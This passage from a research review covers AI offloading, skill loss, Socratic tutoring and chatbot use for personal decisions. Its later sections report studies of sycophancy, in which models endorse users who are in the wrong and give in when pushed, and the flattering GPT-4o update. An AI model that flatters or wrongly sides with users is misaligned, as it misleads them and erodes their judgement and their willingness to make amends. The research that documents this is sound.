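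Longer studies are scarce and don't agree. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a several-week study by Rani and colleagues. People did better with AI's help but didn't improve on their own, and their accuracy on new items just after using AI fell from week to week. The study had no group without AI, so boredom might explain the decline. The same paper cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which people were neither better nor worse once the help was gone. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among students after coursework with AI, but the Middlebury undergraduates in the Contractor and Reyes experiment kept most of their gains for a week.

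*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where people practise for programming competitions, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for signs in their records that AI was replacing practice. Users with stronger signs improved more slowly, except those who had made it onto teams for elite contests, where AI isn't allowed. Perhaps those contestants used AI to practise more because they knew they would have to manage without it, or perhaps only people who used it that way got onto the teams. The data are observational and show slower improvement, not the loss of a skill.

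None of these studies had people hand tasks such as planning a trip or wording a complaint to AI and then tested those people months later. The Vesela respondents' everyday tasks were probably of this kind.

### The case for not learning things

Nobody has time to learn more than a tiny part of what there is to learn. People left tax returns to accountants and brakes to mechanics long before they had chatbots, and hardly anyone thinks worse of them for it. Someone who uses AI to convert a recipe, complain to an airline and repair a spreadsheet misses three small chances to learn, but may have saved an evening. The published Vesela figures include the missed learning but not the time saved.

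It can make sense to skip learning a skill that you would rarely use. Suppose it takes three hours to learn to write spreadsheet formulas, and that each formula then takes one minute to write instead of the three it takes to get one from a chatbot. Learning saves two minutes per formula, so it takes 90 formulas to make up the three hours. Someone who needs five a year would break even in 18 years, and spreadsheets may be obsolete by then.

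Losing a skill can be just as harmless if nobody needs it any more. The fall in Poland matters because doctors there still did hundreds of colonoscopies without AI. If the AI were always on and always worked, patients would have little reason to care what their doctors could find without it.

But the calculation leaves out that people often need a skill to notice when AI has got something wrong. People can judge a birthday message without any special knowledge, but they need to know some tax law to tell whether a chatbot has claimed the right deductions. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz with this in mind, because programmers have to read and correct the code that AI writes. The programmers with AI had fallen furthest behind at finding errors. The calculation also leaves out that some skills are needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that people who don't understand fractions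 will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can add fractions for them. So the case for skipping a skill is strongest where people can judge the result without it and don't need it to learn anything else.

Defenders of offloading also argue that people can put the effort they save into something better. That happened in the Contractor and Reyes experiment, where students wrote less, read more and learned more. But those students had to stay in the room until the session was nearly over and had little else to do. Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that AI will raise learning overall, since many students use it to save time and may spend that time on something else.

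Outside the laboratory, students seem to have spent less time on the problems AI can do and learned less from them. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving points and lines and can't be pasted. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. On a separate college placement test, the time gap also appeared when students were unsupervised but not when they were supervised, so they hadn't simply become quicker.

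Under supervision, the odds of a right answer on the word problems fell by 25% relative to the graph problems. Students who would otherwise have got 70% right would get about 64% right. The margin of error is wide, from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The study also can't show how students used the time they saved, which may have gone to chemistry, a part-time job or sleep.

To find out whether people use the effort they save to learn other things, researchers would have to track how they spend the time. They could give some people AI for a set of tasks and have others do without it for several months, ask both groups to keep diaries, and test everyone without AI some weeks later. The tests would need to cover the skills people had handed over and whatever they said they had taken up instead. If the AI group had fallen behind in bookkeeping but had learned far more Italian, the defenders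 would have a good case. If it was behind in bookkeeping and ahead in nothing, people might still have spent the time well, on friends or rest, but not on learning.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is rare. AI companies' records cover enormous numbers of people, but they mostly show people using skills they already have. Experiments can measure new skills, but only in small groups. The paper therefore doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. Gray Sky AI could start gathering such evidence by asking respondents what they last skipped learning and what they did with the time.

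### Is the cost greater for teenagers?

Few of the Vesela respondents would want a teenager in their life to use an AI that gives quick answers. It makes sense to be more careful with teenagers than with adults. An adult who hands fractions to a chatbot has already learned them and could probably recover the skill with some practice, but a twelve-year-old hasn't learned them yet and will need them for algebra in a year or two. Teenagers also can't judge which skills to leave to AI, because they don't yet know which ones they will need.

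Younger children may be even worse at noticing that they haven't understood something. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* argues that primary school pupils are less likely to question what a chatbot tells them because their awareness of their own thinking is still developing. The argument is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it.

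The experiments don't show that teenagers lose more than adults, at least at first. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot did 0.19 standard deviations worse in their exam, and the adults in the better of the two fractions experiments did 0.20 worse, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison. If teenagers do lose more, the difference will probably appear later, when adults have remembered how to do fractions and teenagers have moved on to algebra without knowing how. None of these experiments followed teenagers for that long.

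Teenagers seem to have changed how they study at least as much as college students have. In the ALEKS records, time on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change in fifth grade. Rismanchian and colleagues think the drop was larger among older students because they have freer access to AI, so the fifth-graders' result may not last. They measured the effect on knowledge only in the college placement test. Many who took it had presumably been in high school recently, but younger pupils may have lost more or less than they did.

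The results look better when a teacher is in charge. Contractor and Reyes cite two experiments, one in after-school English classes in Nigeria, in which pupils practised with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Test scores rose by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations. But students may be worse off when teachers hand their own work to AI. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI support tool to randomly selected teachers at Turkish middle and high schools, and most used it to prepare lectures, exercises or the syllabus. Their students found the courses less enjoyable and interesting, and the students' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, although they hadn't handed over any work themselves.

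## Does an AI that questions its users make them think better?

Students who practised with the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish experiment avoided the loss seen with the plain chatbot, but they did no better in the exam than classmates who had practised with a textbook. Gray Sky AI believes that being challenged not only prevents harm but also sharpens people's thinking. In experiments, people often do better with an AI that questions them than with one that hands over answers. It is less clear whether they also do better than people without AI. Most of the evidence comes from pupils and students, who can't walk away from the questions as easily as someone chatting at home.

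### Four ways to challenge someone

Suppose a woman in Ohio is offered a job in Denver and asks a chatbot whether to take it. An ordinary chatbot might list the pros and cons and recommend that she go. One that challenges her could do at least four other things.

- Ask a question before answering, such as what she would miss most about her present job.
- Give a hint, perhaps that she has compared the two salaries but not the two rents.
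- Argue the opposite case. If she is leaning towards Denver, it makes the best argument for staying in Ohio.
- Make her commit first, by having her write down her decision and her main reason before it gives its own view.

The question helps only if she can work out the answer from what she already knows. To give a hint, the chatbot has to know what she has overlooked, which is easier in mathematics, where it can point towards a correct solution. Arguing the opposite case may bring up something she has been avoiding, but it may also just persuade her. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's opinions. Stating her decision first shows her where she and the AI disagree, but once she has written "I'm going", she may spend the rest of the conversation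 defending it.

The Vesela survey counted people as challenged if any form of questioning by an AI, such as a hint or a counterargument, had made them reconsider something. It therefore can't show whether hints sharpen people's thinking while counterarguments only irritate them.

### Making people think first

Researchers were testing such designs before ChatGPT existed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors' snap judgements. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked out the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

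Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These three designs produced similar results, so the table combines them.

| Group | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown straight away | 56% | 8% |
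| Encouraged to think first | 57% | 27% |

Thinking first more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, but they would still have done better on those questions without the AI. Overall, thinking first made no real difference. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the table implies that when it was right, people who thought first found the ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion straight away. They avoided some bad advice but also missed some good advice. That is worthwhile if the AI's mistakes have serious consequences, as they may for someone about to move to Denver, but not if she only wants a recipe.

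According to the paper's abstract, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice, but the gap in how much people liked them was small and could be due to chance. On a five-point scale of whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the designs that made them think first 3.62, the others 3.78, and working without AI 3.13. They also found the designs that made them think first more complex. The clearer result was that people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a chatbot's popularity is a poor guide to whether it makes people think.

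Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, this group's success rate when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among people who enjoy hard thinking less, it rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier job of finding the right ingredient. People who enjoy hard thinking may also be the ones who ask to be challenged. If they do gain more from it, trials with volunteers could exaggerate how much a questioning chatbot helps everyone else.

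### Asking instead of telling

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested the effect of questions more directly. They asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. One group received an AI's explanation of its assessment, another received the same kind of information as a question, and a third received no feedback. For example, an explanation might say that a man who fell ill after a vaccination didn't necessarily fall ill because of it, while the question would ask whether one thing following another means that the first caused it. People who received questions were better at spotting flawed statements than either of the other groups.

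But the AI was always right, so its questions were in effect hints, and anyone who worked out what they implied would reach the correct answer. A chatbot with a mistaken view of the Denver job could ask equally leading questions and steer the woman to the wrong conclusion, and she might be more convinced of it because she felt she had reached it herself.

Both experiments looked at people's judgements while they had the AI's help. A later experiment by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) looked at what people could do on their own. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* compared two kinds of explanation among 628 people. The usual kind justifies the AI's choice. The other kind predicts what the person would probably choose and explains how the AI's choice differs. A chatbot giving the usual kind might tell the woman to take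 the job because it pays more. A chatbot giving the other kind would say that she is probably thinking of the higher salary, but that the rent in Denver would use up the difference.

People who had received the second kind made better decisions on their own than those who had received the first, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. This is some of the best evidence that the way an AI responds can improve people's own judgement. But the AI addressed people's likely reasoning by telling them things, not by asking them questions. Perhaps the Vesela respondents who felt sharper also benefited more from a chatbot that engaged with their thinking than from the question it asked.

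### Do people learn more when AI holds back the answers?

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes identify six experiments that steered randomly chosen people towards learning from an AI instead of getting answers from it. In four, these people did better on later tests than people who had used the same AI without steering. In one of the four, written advice on how to use AI raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations, and in another, having to take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14. The other two were the Turkish experiment and one by Hou and colleagues, who gave engineering students a structured sequence of prompts.

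The two exceptions were experiments by Bassner and colleagues, who built a tutor for programming students in Munich, and by Franco and colleagues, who advised students in Nottingham on using ChatGPT to learn Esperanto. The table compares results on unaided tests, measured in standard deviations. For programming and Esperanto, the third column gives the difference between the two AI groups' results.

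| Experiment | How it steered people | Compared with ordinary AI use | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | Hints instead of solutions | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Hou and colleagues, construction engineering | Structured prompts | +0.78 | +0.86 |
| Bassner and colleagues, programming | Tutor that guides students | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Franco and colleagues, Esperanto | Written advice on learning with AI | −0.16 | −0.12 |

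The third column is the closer match to the Vesela survey, which compared AI users who had been challenged with AI users who hadn't. But the last column matters more for Gray Sky AI's question, which is whether being challenged makes people think better. In the Turkish experiment, students with the hint-giving tutor did better than those with the plain chatbot only because the plain chatbot had held its users back. The gap between 76% and 48% could have a similar cause. People whose AI challenges them may think about as well as they would have without AI, while people whose AI never challenges them think less well.

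The engineering result is by far the largest, and it comes from one of the smallest experiments, with 95 undergraduates. *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that 119 people enrolled and that the researchers removed those with missing data. If the removed students were the ones who struggled with the prompts, the gain would look larger than it was. I expect a repeat of the experiment to find a smaller effect.

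The programming experiment shows why a tutor shouldn't be judged by how well people do while using it. In *Less stress, better scores, same learning*, Bassner and colleagues gave students 90 minutes for an exercise in the programming language Java. Both AI groups did better on it than students working alone, but the supervised test afterwards showed that neither had learned more than students without AI. The Esperanto experiment shows that stopping people from taking shortcuts doesn't guarantee that they will do something more useful instead. The advice led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but their exam scores didn't rise.

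All these tests covered a subject that people had just studied. Someone who learns more Esperanto from a chatbot that holds back answers hasn't necessarily become better at thinking in general, or at handling a job offer.

### An hour with a Socratic chatbot

Socratic questioning means drawing out people's reasoning by asking what they mean, how they know it and what would follow if it were true. Favero and colleagues built a chatbot called MAIKE that does this with pupils' essays. It looks for weak arguments in a draft, asks about one of them and follows up on the pupil's reply. Then it helps the pupil plan a revision but doesn't write any of it.

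The researchers tested MAIKE in June and July 2026 with 65 pupils, mostly aged around 17, at four Swiss secondary schools. The pupils wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then had about an hour to revise it with a chatbot. Half were randomly assigned to use MAIKE. The others used a chatbot that ran on the same language model and looked the same, but followed a single general instruction to tutor them without writing the essay.

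MAIKE changed the conversations. Pupils who used it engaged with the argument itself in 56% of their messages, compared with 44% in the other group, where more messages were about wording or where to put things. But the essays improved about equally. Teachers who didn't know which chatbot a pupil had used gave higher overall marks to the final draft for 12 of 30 MAIKE pupils and 13 of 32 others. The logic of the argument, which MAIKE was meant to help with, improved for 5 MAIKE pupils and 11 of the others. Three essays got worse overall, all in the other group.

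With so few pupils, most of these differences could be due to chance. The marking was also unreliable enough that the researchers had to drop two of their five criteria, on which the teachers agreed no more often than they would have by luck. The comparison was demanding because the ordinary chatbot also refused to write the essay. The trial shows that an elaborate system of questions did no better in an hour than a simple tutor, but it leaves open whether asking questions is better than giving answers.

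Pupils may benefit from the questions only if they act on them. Among those with MAIKE, pupils who more often discussed an idea and then made a real change to the essay tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.49. Keener or abler pupils may have been more likely both to revise this way and to improve. Favero and colleagues also cite records of more than 14,000 students, about half of whom made no revisions after getting feedback from AI. The woman with the job offer could also answer five searching questions and then do what she had always intended.

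Some earlier studies of Socratic chatbots were more encouraging. In one cited by Favero and colleagues, Namaziandost and Teng reported larger gains in critical thinking with a Socratic chatbot than with a general one or with no AI. That is close to what Gray Sky AI believes. Wang found that students learning to write in a second language got better at using evidence and answering counterarguments with an AI that only asked questions. But Wang compared the AI with feedback from teachers and classmates, so the result doesn't show that questions work better than other help from AI.

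### AI tutors against human teachers

The most widely reported success for an AI that makes people try first comes from a Harvard physics course. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with classes in which students work on problems together and the teacher gives feedback. The experiment included 194 students, who each took two lessons, according to an earlier version of the paper, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*. The students learned more with the AI tutor.

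Kestin gave the AI tutor the same exercises as the class and the feedback notes he planned to use in class, according to KQED. It had instructions to encourage students to think and try a problem before it revealed the answer. But the students with AI also had a tutor to themselves and could decide how long to spend. The experiment can't separate the effect of those advantages from the effect of having to try first. It would have needed a third group using the same tutor with the same notes, but with instructions to give answers straight away.

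Other trials of AI tutors have the same limitation. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a graduate school admission test. The result is impressive because each AI tutor was just a language model with two sets of instructions, but it doesn't show which of the tutor's behaviours helped.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi describe a trial of Socratic tutoring with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got a mathematics question wrong, the platform offered a written hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with an AI that asked questions to help the pupil find the mistake. Human tutors checked every message from the AI and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it.

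| Help after a mistake | Right on second attempt | Right on first question of next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| AI tutor checked by a human | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The second attempt was at the same question, so the last column is the better measure of learning. In that column, the AI led the human tutors by 5.5 points, but the range runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. Its ten-point lead over the written hints is much more certain. Those hints were fixed texts, so the result favours a conversation, with either an AI or a human, over a hint that can't respond. Google had an obvious interest in the outcome, and it tested the AI with a teacher alongside.

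### Study modes

OpenAI (study mode), Google (Guided Learning) and Anthropic (learning mode) now offer a chatbot setting that questions users. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes the first two as step-by-step tutors that ask questions and check understanding before giving the full answer. When the paper appeared in October 2025, nobody had systematically evaluated such modes in live classrooms.

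Contractor and Reyes summarise a large, more recent trial of Google's mode in Sierra Leone. The LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes either to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to carry on as usual. The 1,423 pupils in the analysis took a final test without AI, and the classes that had used Guided Learning scored 0.26 standard deviations higher. This is stronger evidence than any of the one-hour experiments, because the trial lasted two months and took place in ordinary lessons. But no class used ordinary Gemini, so the trial can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of using Gemini at all. The pupils also didn't have to choose the mode themselves.

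OpenAI's results for study mode are mixed. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tracks how AI shapes student performance over time* reports that students who used it scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those who used traditional online resources. In neuroscience, they also scored higher, but the difference could have been due to chance, according to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*. Here too, the comparison group had no chatbot, so the results don't show whether a chatbot that questions students helps them more than one that simply answers.

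OpenAI says in *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* that exam scores can't show how AI affects someone's progress over time, and that it has developed new measures with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group. A commentary from Durham University, *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, expresses suspicion of a company that invents a measure for its own product. The suspicion is fair, but OpenAI is right that a single exam shows little about lasting effects. A trial with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia should provide better evidence. OpenAI had published no long-term results when Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) appeared in March.

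### Would people choose to be questioned?

In the Vesela survey, 63% of respondents wanted AI to help them think a decision through but leave the choice to them. That preference is easy to state in a survey, but people may feel differently when they ask a chatbot a question late at night and it replies with another question.

People don't always prefer what they think helps them most. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), instructors tried a Socratic chatbot and one that gave long explanations. Only 39% preferred the chatbot they thought had taught them more. Many liked the explanations better but thought they had learned more from the questions, and they described the choice as efficiency versus depth. People's answers to a survey about which AI they want will therefore depend on whether they are thinking about saving time or improving themselves.

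Even people who accept being questioned get tired of it. In the British trial, the tutors changed about a quarter of the AI's messages, and 44% of those changes were to the pace, so that the questions wouldn't exasperate the pupil. One tutor said the AI would ask further questions after a correct answer, and a typical child would respond, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Adults have the same complaint. Early users of *Critical Inker* (2026), a Socratic writing tool, found that it sometimes asked about things they felt they had already dealt with. A daily user has no tutor to hold back the questions and can switch to another chatbot in seconds.

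Whether people ask for answers or explanations seems to depend on what they have at stake. In the Contractor and Reyes experiment, students knew they would later take a test without AI and that their pay depended on how they did. A research assistant read their ChatGPT conversations and found that 46 students only had it explain things or comment on their work, 20 also had it do some of the work, and 7 only had it do the work. In the better of the two fractions experiments by Liu and colleagues, where pay didn't depend on the answers, most people with AI used it mainly to get answers.

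On that evidence, the 63% may be more sincere than they seem. People have a lot at stake in a decision about a job or a marriage, and may put up with some questions to get it right. They have little reason to put up with them for a spreadsheet or a letter to an airline, and the people who handed over many everyday tasks reported the most skipped learning.

People can know that how they use AI matters without changing how they use it. When Contractor and Reyes asked students how AI affects learning, 69% of those whose answers could be analysed said it depended on how people use it. But *AI at School* describes a "five percent problem" with educational software that predates today's chatbots. In studies of these tools, only about 5% of students used them as recommended and got the intended benefit, and those students tended to be richer and already doing well. The figure may not carry over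 to chatbots, but it is a reason to doubt that an optional setting will reach the people who need it most.

Companies can reach people who would never open a settings menu by making questions part of the ordinary chatbot. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI said it planned to train this behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked best. But someone who needs a bus timetable would then face questions too. The chatbot would have to judge when questions would help, and the British tutors had to correct that judgement in an AI built for teaching.

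### Has anyone tested Vesela?

Lagonsin mentions no test of the Vesela model. The survey didn't test it either, because the respondents were users of any AI chatbot, and few of them may have tried Vesela. Even if being challenged by ChatGPT had made them think better, Vesela might ask worse questions, or ask so many that people stopped using it.

Gray Sky AI is well placed to test this. It could randomly give half of its new users a version that answers directly, and later ask everyone, including those who had stopped using either version, to work through some unfamiliar decisions without AI. If the test left out people who had stopped, and those who disliked hard thinking were more likely to stop using the chatbot that questions them, that chatbot would appear to have improved its users' thinking even if it hadn't.

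## What happens when people take personal decisions to an AI?

People who ask a chatbot about a job or a marriage mostly want help with that decision, whether or not the help makes them better at making the next one. In the Vesela survey, Lagonsin reports, 70% of respondents use AI in personal decisions, 73% had used it for something involving another person, and 53% said that when AI hadn't helped, it had agreed with them. Researchers can check how common such requests are from chat records, which don't rely on memory. They have also run experiments on what people do after a chatbot agrees with them or gives them advice.

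### How many people ask, and how often?

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering them so that each user counted once left about 639,000. An AI system then identified about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those 38,000, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money.

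The 6% is a share of conversations, while the Vesela survey's 70% is a share of people. Someone who asks for recipes and football scores for a month, and once asks whether to leave a job, belongs to the 70% even though hardly any of their conversations were personal. If each conversation has a 6% chance of being a request for guidance, 71% of people will have made at least one after 20 conversations, which a daily user reaches in less than three weeks.

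But people may not be equally likely to ask. The same 6% could come from a third of users who seek guidance in 18% of their conversations, while everyone else never does. The share of people who had ever asked could then never exceed a third. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by following the same people over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) does this, counting how many participants used ChatGPT in a given role at least once and how often each did so. Most used it as an assistant, for jobs such as drafting emails, or as an adviser on subjects such as health and money. Its use as a companion was growing, mostly by voice.

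Anthropic also used a narrower definition, counting a conversation only if the person asked what to do. A Vesela respondent who had AI compare two salaries could say they had involved it in a decision about a job. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. Gray Sky AI surveyed only daily users and didn't limit its count to those who regularly ask for advice, so its figure of 70% is believable.

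The 73% probably consists largely of smaller matters, such as wording a message. Conversations seeking relationship guidance made up 12% of Anthropic's 6%, or about one conversation in 140. At that rate, someone would need about 180 conversations to have a 73% chance of at least one being about relationships. But counting conversations understates how much people put into the personal ones. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about relationships, health and personal reflection tended to be longer than translations or requests for images.

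### Why chatbots agree with people

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the chatbot flatter users. OpenAI said it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which had weakened another signal that limited flattery.

Ratings matter because developers use them to train chatbots. They first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then train it on example conversations in which an assistant answers well. After that, they collect judgements, often from people, about which of two answers is better, and train the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. If raters choose the more agreeable answer even slightly more often, the model can learn to be agreeable. This is the usual explanation for sycophancy, but two studies from late 2026 suggest that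 it is incomplete.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study for Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of people's judgements of AI answers. In one, paid workers preferred the more agreeable of two answers in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable in 24.9%. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In the third collection, drawn from people in five countries, they were almost equal. Much of the preference for agreeable answers was harmless, since it appeared when users were right. But when Chatbot Arena users made a mistaken claim about morals or other people, voters still favoured the more agreeable answer, by 23 percentage points. In the five-country collection, people leaned slightly the other way. How much a model learns to flatter may therefore depend on whom the developer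 asks and how.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. The researchers tested three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The test closest to personal advice measures how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts the user's version of events. The table shows the results on that test.

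| Model | After predicting text | After example conversations | After training on preferred answers | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all the increase came from the example conversations. On this test and two others, training on preferred answers made a model more sycophantic in only four of nine comparisons, by about four points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers, who choose the examples, are more responsible than users who like flattery.

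But these are small models, and the leading companies don't release copies from each stage. If some of the example conversations came from older chatbots, they could also pass on a habit those chatbots learned from ratings. The GPT-4o update shows that ratings can make a chatbot noticeably worse when a company relies on them too much. Ratings can therefore add to sycophancy, though most of it may come from elsewhere.

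Information about the user can also make a chatbot more likely to agree when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the question, the share of such replies rose by 7 percentage points. Daily users are the most likely to have a chatbot that stores information about them.

### How often do current models do it?

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in ten-message conversations. A separate AI system played a user who wanted a particular answer and kept pressing for it. In one illustration, a team leader believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model fails if it first points out that nothing proves this, but then takes the team leader's side when asked.

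Under ordinary instructions, the models failed in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the conversations, and five of the eight failed in roughly half or more. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27%. About a third of the failures were severe, and 94% of them came after the first reply. Someone who asks a single question is therefore less likely to meet sycophancy than someone who argues.

Pulipaka and colleagues designed these conversations to provoke sycophancy, and when they had two versions of a scenario, they preferred the one that had made another model fail. The failure rates are useful for comparing models, but they are too high to describe everyday use. Anthropic's records give a closer estimate, with sycophancy in 9% of Claude's conversations about personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. These figures depend on an AI grader made by the same company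 and describe models from early 2026.

Both studies found more sycophancy on family and relationship matters than on most other topics. Anthropic found that people pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other conversations, and that Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when people pushed back as when they didn't. A chatbot also gets only the user's side of a quarrel and has no way to check it.

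Developers can reduce sycophancy through training and instructions. Anthropic trained its next models on invented conversations about relationships, and Claude Opus 4.7 was then half as sycophantic as its predecessor on that subject, although other changes between the two may have contributed. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. But the models also became colder. Gemini ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared about their feelings or situation in 42% of the conversations that tested for this, up from 5.5%. Instructions that asked for both warmth and accuracy avoided most of the coldness and still cut sycophancy by roughly half or more, though the researchers had tuned those instructions to do well on their own test.

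### What agreement does to a quarrel

The best-known study of sycophancy and personal advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 models with people. They gave the models three sets of messages and measured how often each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

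One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder describes an exchange with someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

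Another set described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. In the last set, 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models 48% more. The paper's chart shows each model's distance from the human figure, so this is probably a gap in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. For both of these sets, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave 885 such replies to the 3,027 general requests, so it endorsed the user's action in far fewer than 87% of all its replies.

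Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it in a live chat with an AI that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right.

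| Experiment | People | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect of approval on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had already made up their minds, but they were still sizeable for a single conversation. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the messages participants wrote to the other person contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an approving reply. Neither the reply's tone nor whether it was labelled as AI changed how far approval swayed people, although they trusted a reply less when they believed it came from AI. The approving AI also mentioned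 the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

It is harder to say that approval made anyone's judgement worse. In the imagined disputes, forum users had already decided who was in the wrong, but nobody could check who was to blame in the participants' real conflicts. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. The study also measured what people intended to do, and people often don't follow through on an intention to apologise.

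A larger problem is that the study compared the agreeing AI only with one that disapproved of what people had done, and no group went without a chat. The difference between the groups may therefore come from the disapproval alone. If people normally rate themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right, the agreeing AI may leave them at 5 while the disapproving one lowers them to 4. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them for approval.

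### Do people want a chatbot to agree with them?

Participants in the live chats rated the approving AI's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. The 53% of Vesela respondents who complained that AI had gone along with them seem to want one that doesn't.

Part of the explanation is that the Vesela question left out agreement that pleased people. Cheng and colleagues also asked for ratings straight after the chat, while Gray Sky AI asked people to look back. A woman who comes away convinced that her sister is being unreasonable may be delighted with the chatbot that evening but think less of it a month later, when her sister still isn't answering her calls.

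People may also not complain about a chatbot's flattery because they don't notice it. Participants often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in one of the experiments, those who thought their adviser more objective were swayed more.

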